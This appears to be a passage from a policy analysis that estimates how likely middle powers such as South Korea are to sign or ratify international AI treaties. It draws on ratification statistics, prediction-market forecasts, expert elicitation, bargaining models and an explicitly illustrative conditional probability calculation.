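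Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty (45%) had signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru had not. Only one of the five Latin American negotiators had signed, compared with four of the other six.

The signing rate among the Council of Europe's own members depends even more on how one defines the group. Fifteen of the 46 members had signed, or 33%. All 15 were among the 19 members outside the EU, a rate of 79% for that group. None of the 27 EU members had signed separately, presumably because they left signing to the EU.

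For ratification, the count is zero of 20. Taken literally, this would mean that no signatory will ever ratify, which is absurd. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one success and one failure to the record:

(0 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 4.5%.

The rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any data came in. With no ratifications in the data, the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Another common choice, adding half a success and half a failure to the data, gives only 2.4%.

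Another approach is to estimate how high the true chance could be if zero ratifications among 20 states were a fairly unlucky result. If each state independently had a 14% chance of ratifying by October, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 did. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 14%.

The 4.5% and 14% figures are estimates of the chance that a state similar to Canada would already have ratified, not forecasts of whether Canada will ratify by a given date. Even as estimates of that chance, they have serious problems.

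The first problem is that the states have had different amounts of time to ratify. Nine signed on the opening day and had been signatories for more than two years, but Albania had been one for only four months. Together, the 20 states had spent about 33 years as signatories without ratifying. If every state had the same constant hazard of ratifying, a hazard as high as 0.09 a year would still produce no ratifications about 5% of the time. That hazard gives each state about a 24% chance of ratifying within three years, well above the 14% bound.

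The hazard is also unlikely to be constant, because governments usually need time after signing to prepare their laws. According to the news site Meta.mk, North Macedonia's next steps after signing in May 2026 were a pre-ratification analysis and changes to national law. An early period with no ratifications is therefore weak evidence about later years.

Forecasts based on a lack of early ratifications can be badly wrong, as the Kyoto Protocol shows. Yamagata and colleagues note that no developed country ratified it in the first two years, but almost every country eventually did. A forecaster who applied Laplace's rule to 30 developed countries after two years would have estimated about a 3% chance that a given country would ratify.

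The 20 states' decisions may also depend on one another. Several governments could be waiting to see how the EU applies the treaty, or whether other states ratify it. If the 20 decisions provide only as much information as five independent ones, Laplace's estimate rises to 14% and the upper bound to 45%.

A chance of perhaps 20–30% over the next three years seems more realistic for a typical signatory, since some will finish their legal work in that time. This is a judgement, and the 20 zeros are only weak evidence for or against it. The chance for the United States is surely much lower, because the Trump administration is hostile to international AI rules.

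The treaty has no specific duties on frontier AI, so ratification would be weak evidence that Canada or Japan would accept inspections or a training limit. Refusal to ratify would be stronger evidence that they would not, because a government that cannot get such a mild treaty through parliament would probably struggle with a stricter one.

### What treaty records leave out

Treaty records can overstate participation because they cover only concluded treaties. Suppose governments try to negotiate ten strict treaties and conclude three, and half of the invited states join each of the three. The records would show 50% participation, but the figure for all ten attempts would be 15%. Shallow treaties also tend to attract more members, so an average over past treaties will overstate likely participation in a strict AI agreement.

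A forecast of whether a country will join a treaty that does not exist yet must include the chance that governments will conclude the treaty. Ratification data cannot be used to estimate that chance. If it were 10%, and the country had a 26% chance of joining once the treaty was concluded, the overall chance of it joining would be less than 3%.

Treaty records are also a poor guide to how other countries respond when a great power stays out. The United States had ratified only 74 of the 255 treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied by the end of 2000, but many of the other 181 concerned places such as the Baltic Sea, where nobody expected it to join. When the United States rejects a demanding global treaty, other countries may share its objections, so low membership could result from the treaty's demands, American absence or both.

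Ideally, researchers would compare two similar treaties, one with the United States and one without. The Kyoto Protocol comes close because the Bush administration rejected it in March 2001, but governments meeting in Marrakech settled many of its rules that November. Ratifications rose sharply afterwards, but nobody can know how many more countries would have joined if the United States had stayed in, or how many fewer without the new rules.

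The Kyoto Protocol shows that middle powers sometimes accept binding limits even when the United States does not. The EU, Japan and Canada ratified it in 2002. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Such withdrawals are unusual, but a study that counted only ratifications would have missed this one.

The MIRI plan also implies that the main countries would have to join quickly, within about two years of a US-China deal. For 80% of them to join by then, the yearly hazard would have to be about 0.80, nearly 40 times the average for environmental treaties in their first three years. The ban on chip sales to non-members is meant to produce such an increase, but few past treaties have threatened non-members with a penalty as severe. A crisis can also make governments act quickly, as Chernobyl did, though such cases are too rare to show how much an AI crisis would raise the hazard.

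## Estimating participation from expert judgement and simulation

To estimate how likely governments are to conclude a strict AI treaty, forecasters have to ask experts, model the bargaining or simulate the talks. An estimate with illustrative inputs puts South Korea's chance of ratifying a binding treaty on frontier AI by the end of 2030 at about 5%, and its chance of joining a semi-binding arrangement on incident reports at about one in three. Most of the difference comes from how likely each agreement is to exist in time for South Korea to join.

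### Writing a question that someone can settle

Besides a state, a treaty and a date, a usable forecasting question names the legal act, the minimum content of the commitment and the source that decides. For example:

> Will South Korea deposit an instrument of ratification, acceptance, approval or accession to a frontier AI treaty by 31 December 2030, according to the treaty's depositary? The treaty must require parties to do at least one of the following for models trained with more than 10^26 operations: ensure independent testing before release, report serious incidents by a fixed deadline, or limit training.

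Signing the treaty would not count, and neither would joining the Framework Convention, which contains none of the three duties. The question also needs a rule for cases where South Korea ratifies a treaty before it enters into force. Under the rules of Manifold's play-money betting market on a proposed treaty, *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, such early ratifications count and the depositary's records are decisive.

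The choice of legal act can change the forecast a lot. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 19 people answering *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030. At about the same time, the platform's forecast for *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was 20%. The two groups of forecasters may have differed, but one would expect the second forecast to be lower because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it.

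The resolution of a vaguely worded forecasting question can depend on who judges it. Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit* was about "concrete and meaningful commitments" and resolved No, but another judge might have decided differently which commitments were meaningful.

A precisely worded forecasting question can exclude the event readers care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. Similarly, the Korean question would resolve No if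 South Korea joined a demanding arrangement without treaty force, so that outcome needs a separate question.

Readers also need to know what the forecasters were predicting. The same institute once asked its panel what share of its members would later say AI progress had been rapid. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

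### Reference classes and expert panels

A forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. For South Korea's chance of ratifying an AI treaty soon after it opens, the class could be all environmental treaties, which countries rarely ratified within three years. It could also be South Korea's own record, which includes its slow movement on the cybercrime convention, or treaties that came with a specific reward, such as the reactor in 1975. These classes give different forecasts, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. Using several at least shows how much the forecast depends on the choice.

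Experts can then adjust the starting figure. In a structured elicitation, each expert first gives a probability and the reasons for it in private, so that nobody follows the most senior person. A facilitator shows the group the answers with names removed, the experts discuss them, and each gives a final figure in private. A panel on South Korea should include treaty lawyers, people who know the ministries and the chip industry, and generalists with a good forecasting record.

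Suppose five experts estimate South Korea's chance of ratifying a treaty that the United States has not joined, and answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 45%. The median is 10% and the mean is 14%. The median is safer if the fifth expert misread the question. But that expert may know of an offer that would persuade South Korea to ratify, so the facilitator should ask the expert to explain the 45% before choosing how to combine the answers.

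Combining experts' predictions usually makes them more accurate. For *Predicting Paris*, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues surveyed experts before the 2015 Paris climate conference on what governments would agree. The combined predictions were significantly more accurate than those of individual experts.

Forecasts from a small panel can be fragile. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop on AI policy with about 20 experts and professional forecasters. Only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers thought the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information could easily change them.

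### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment Open (2025) asked when the United States and China would reach their next agreement, and counted a joint statement as well as a signed text. The crowd's final forecast gave a 51% chance to a date before 25 July 2025. The question resolved that way in June, so the score for that answer was

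(0.51 − 1)² ≈ 0.24.

That is barely better than tossing a coin. But one score is weak evidence about the crowd's forecasting skill, since 51% may have been a sensible forecast at the time.

Scoring is even less informative for unlikely events. Suppose many treaty questions each have a true 10% chance of resolving Yes, and one forecaster always answers 10% while another always answers 5%. On average their scores would differ by only 0.0025, and it would take nearly 600 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. There will never be 600 frontier AI treaties, so it is better to choose forecasters by testing them on related events that happen often, such as whether a bill passes committee or which governments sign a declaration.

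Good short-term forecasters may still do worse on questions about 2030. *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, found that both specialists and generalists were less accurate about more distant events. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) adds that the study did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile.

### What forecasters expect from AI agreements

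The table gives forecasts about international AI agreements. Two come from Manifold play-money markets with very few traders, *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* and *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. None of the forecasts concerns a named middle power.

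| Event | Chance | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% | 110 | Late 2025 or 2026 | Metaculus |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | 144 | Undated | Metaculus |
| The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 12% | 31 | Late 2025 or 2026 | Metaculus |
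| An international agency to oversee very powerful AI exists before 2030 | 42% | 86 | Late 2025 or 2026 | Metaculus |
| A new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members exists before 2029 | 49% | 90 | Late 2025 or 2026 | Metaculus |
| An AI watchdog modelled on the IAEA is in legal force by the end of May 2027 | 64% | About 20 | Undated | Manifold |
| An international moratorium on frontier AGI development begins by the end of 2033 | 23% | About 9 | Undated | Manifold |

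Forecasters think new institutions are much more likely than limits. The G7 question is the most relevant to middle powers. The United States is the only G7 country that hosts a frontier developer, so any organisation that qualified would include at least two middle powers. But an organisation could qualify by doing research or holding meetings, without imposing any duties on its members. The G7 also does not include South Korea, another middle power.

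That forecast was 35% in Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, probably at an earlier date, since four fewer people had answered. Forecasters disagreed about the effect of American opposition. The site listed it in one entry as a reason for a lower chance and in another as a reason for a higher one, perhaps because other countries might organise without Washington.

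Metaculus forecasters have shifted toward a later date for a treaty that includes both the United States and China. In mid-2025, they put the chance at 19% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Their later estimates were 12% and 45%. There are so few forecasters that a handful of new ones could have caused the change.

In the table, Manifold's traders gave a 64% chance to an AI watchdog by May 2027, while Metaculus' forecasters gave a similar agency only 42%, even though their deadline was more than two years later. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The Framework Convention had one ratification after two years, and no government has published a treaty that would create an AI watchdog, so 64% looks far too high. Manifold's market has 20 traders and uses no real money, so people have little reason to correct the estimate.

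### Bargaining models

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, forecasts negotiations from information about the people and organisations that take part. An expert estimates three things for each actor: its position on a numerical scale, its influence, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue compared with other things. Multiplying influence by salience gives the actor's weight. The simplest prediction is the weighted average of the positions,

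Σ(position × influence × salience) ÷ Σ(influence × salience).

Suppose South Korea is deciding how strict an incident-reporting duty to accept under an international arrangement. Strictness runs from 0, where companies report only if they want to, to 100, where they must report within 72 hours or pay heavy fines. All the numbers below are invented.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
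|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's office | 60 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Science ministry | 40 | 70 | 0.8 | 56 |
| AI and chip companies | 10 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

The weighted average is about 35, which might mean a loose deadline and small fines. The weighted median is the position at which the weights, added up from the lowest position, reach half their total, which here is 75. The companies have a weight of 54, and adding the ministry brings the sum to 110, so the median is the ministry's position, 40.

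An AI accident might raise the issue's salience for the president's office to 0.9. The average would then rise to 41, but the median would stay at 40, because the ministry and the companies would together have more than half of the weight even if the president's office cared about nothing else. The average suits decisions that the actors settle by compromise, while the median suits those where a majority can impose its choice.

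The full models add bargaining. In the Predictioneer's Game, one of Bueno de Mesquita's models, actors press one another over several rounds to change their positions, and the model calculates who gives way. In the Exchange Model, which the Dutch social scientist Frans Stokman helped develop, actors trade concessions across issues. For example, Korean companies might accept a reporting duty in return for faster data-centre permits.

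There is little evidence on how accurate these models are. Sprinz and colleagues used both models to predict the Paris agreement and compared the predictions with the texts that governments adopted. They found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Bueno de Mesquita and Stokman were both on the team, so they were partly evaluating their own work. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, both had independently predicted that governments would fail to agree on binding action, according to Grist's *Can game theory predict what will happen at the UN climate negotiations*. Stokman's forecast of a weak, voluntary agreement with a limited fund for adaptation was good, but it covered only one summit.

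Grist doubts that game theory can account for political momentum or diplomats' exhaustion. A more basic objection is that the model depends on experts for its inputs. If they already know what each actor will accept, they know most of the answer, and the calculation may add little. A fair test would be to publish forecasts in advance, then compare the full model's accuracy with that of the simple weighted average and the same experts' own predictions.

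For AI treaties, countries' positions are uncertain. The South Korean government has never said publicly what it would accept on inspections of chip factories, so an analyst would have to guess. These models are also better at predicting what a treaty will contain than whether a country will ratify it years later, perhaps under another president.

### Simulated negotiations

Researchers have begun using language models to play the role of governments. *TradeWar* (2026) puts them in trade negotiations between anonymous, simplified countries. The paper warns against using the simulation for policy recommendations and describes its scope as "non-predictive". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reviews studies in which models played the board game Diplomacy, ran countries in invented crises and re-enacted the two world wars. Re-enactments are a poor test of prediction because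 the models' training data includes how both wars ended.

None of these simulations covers AI treaty talks, so they provide no evidence about what South Korea would do in such talks. People also play out AI crises in role-playing games such as Intelligence Rising. These games can reveal moves that planners had missed, but the players know they will not face the consequences, and a few sessions are not enough to estimate a probability.

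A researcher could test a simulation on events that the model cannot have read about. For example, a model trained before November 2026 could play the governments that the United States invited to sign the Pax Silica declaration. If it predicted the signatories better than a simple rule such as "members of the initiative sign", it would still need to pass a harder test on ratification, where parliaments matter and delays last for years.

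Language models can also forecast directly, without acting out a negotiation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts interviewed think they still trail the best human forecasters on them. An estimate for South Korea depends heavily on conditional questions, such as what Seoul would do if the United States joined.

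Conditional forecasts made by people are also hard to check. Metaculus once asked for the chance of a US-China AI treaty with and without a TikTok ban or forced sale in the United States. The ban or sale happened, so Metaculus annulled the question that assumed neither would, and we can't check whether its 5% forecast was reasonable.

### A conditional estimate for South Korea

The following estimate uses four inputs. All are illustrations, not measurements:

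- There is a 15% chance that a binding frontier AI treaty opens early enough for South Korea to ratify it by the end of 2030.
- If it opens, there is a 60% chance that the United States joins.
- If the United States joins, there is a 50% chance that South Korea ratifies in time.
- If the United States stays out, that chance is 10%.

The overall chance is

0.15 × (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.15 × 0.34 ≈ 5%.

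Almost nine-tenths of this comes from cases where the United States joins. The inputs imply a 9% chance that a treaty opens and the United States joins it, within the 5–12% range of Metaculus forecasts on US-China agreements.

The 60% figure makes sense only if governments would seldom open a treaty for signature that Washington had not helped to write. It is also on the high side if joining requires American ratification. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI interviewed arms control negotiators, told Shapira in October 2026 that a treaty with China is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it (*“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). If the middle powers wrote the treaty themselves, the chance that the United States would join might be 10%, and the estimate for South Korea would fall to about 2%.

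A similar calculation for a semi-binding arrangement on incident reports could start with a 50% chance that it opens in time and a 50% chance that the United States takes part. South Korea might then join with a chance of 80% if the United States does and 50% if it doesn't. These inputs are higher because Singapore has already suggested a pilot, and Seoul could join without a vote in the National Assembly. The result is

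0.50 × (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 33%.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Treaty: input range | Treaty: result | Reporting arrangement: input range | Reporting arrangement: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opens in time | 5–30% | 1.7–10% | 25–75% | 16–49% |
| The US joins | 20–90% | 2.7–6.9% | 20–80% | 28–37% |
| South Korea joins if the US does | 20–80% | 2.4–7.8% | 60–95% | 28–36% |
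| South Korea joins if the US does not | 2–30% | 4.6–6.3% | 25–75% | 26–39% |

The chance that an agreement opens in time matters most in both cases, because it multiplies everything else. American membership matters much more for the treaty than for the reporting arrangement, which Seoul might well join without the United States. The 5% estimate for the treaty is only a rough guide, since the result would be 0.3% with all four inputs at the low end of their ranges and about 22% with all four at the high end.

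The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, although a single event could change all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

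Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident early enough to matter. After an accident, a treaty might have a 50% chance of opening in time and an 80% chance of attracting the United States. South Korea's chance of ratifying might be 70% if the United States joined and 30% if it did not. South Korea's overall chance of ratifying after an accident would then be 31%. Without an accident, suppose the treaty has a 10% chance of opening and the other inputs keep their original values, which gives South Korea a 3.4% chance. The combined estimate is about 6%, and about half of it comes from the accident scenario.

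If South Korea has a 50% chance of ratifying when the United States joins and a 10% chance when it doesn't, it doesn't follow that American membership would raise the chance by 40 points. An accident could persuade both governments, in which case South Korea might have ratified even if the United States had not.

Some events should change the inputs well before 2030:

- **An official draft treaty by the end of 2027** could raise the first input from 15% to about 40%, and South Korea's chance of ratifying to about 14%. If governments had no draft by the end of 2028, the first input should fall to perhaps 3% and the result to 1%, because South Korea would have too little time.
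- **A US-China agreement on advance notice of training runs** should raise both the chance of a treaty and the chance of American membership. Another general statement about human control should hardly change them.
- **An invitation to a reporting pilot with fixed deadlines** could raise the chance that the arrangement opens from 50% to 80%, and South Korea's chance of joining to about 52%.
- **A Korean bill that sets a deadline for companies to report AI incidents** should raise both Korean inputs for the reporting arrangement, because ministries would have begun the legal work. It should raise the treaty inputs much less if the treaty also limited training or required inspections.
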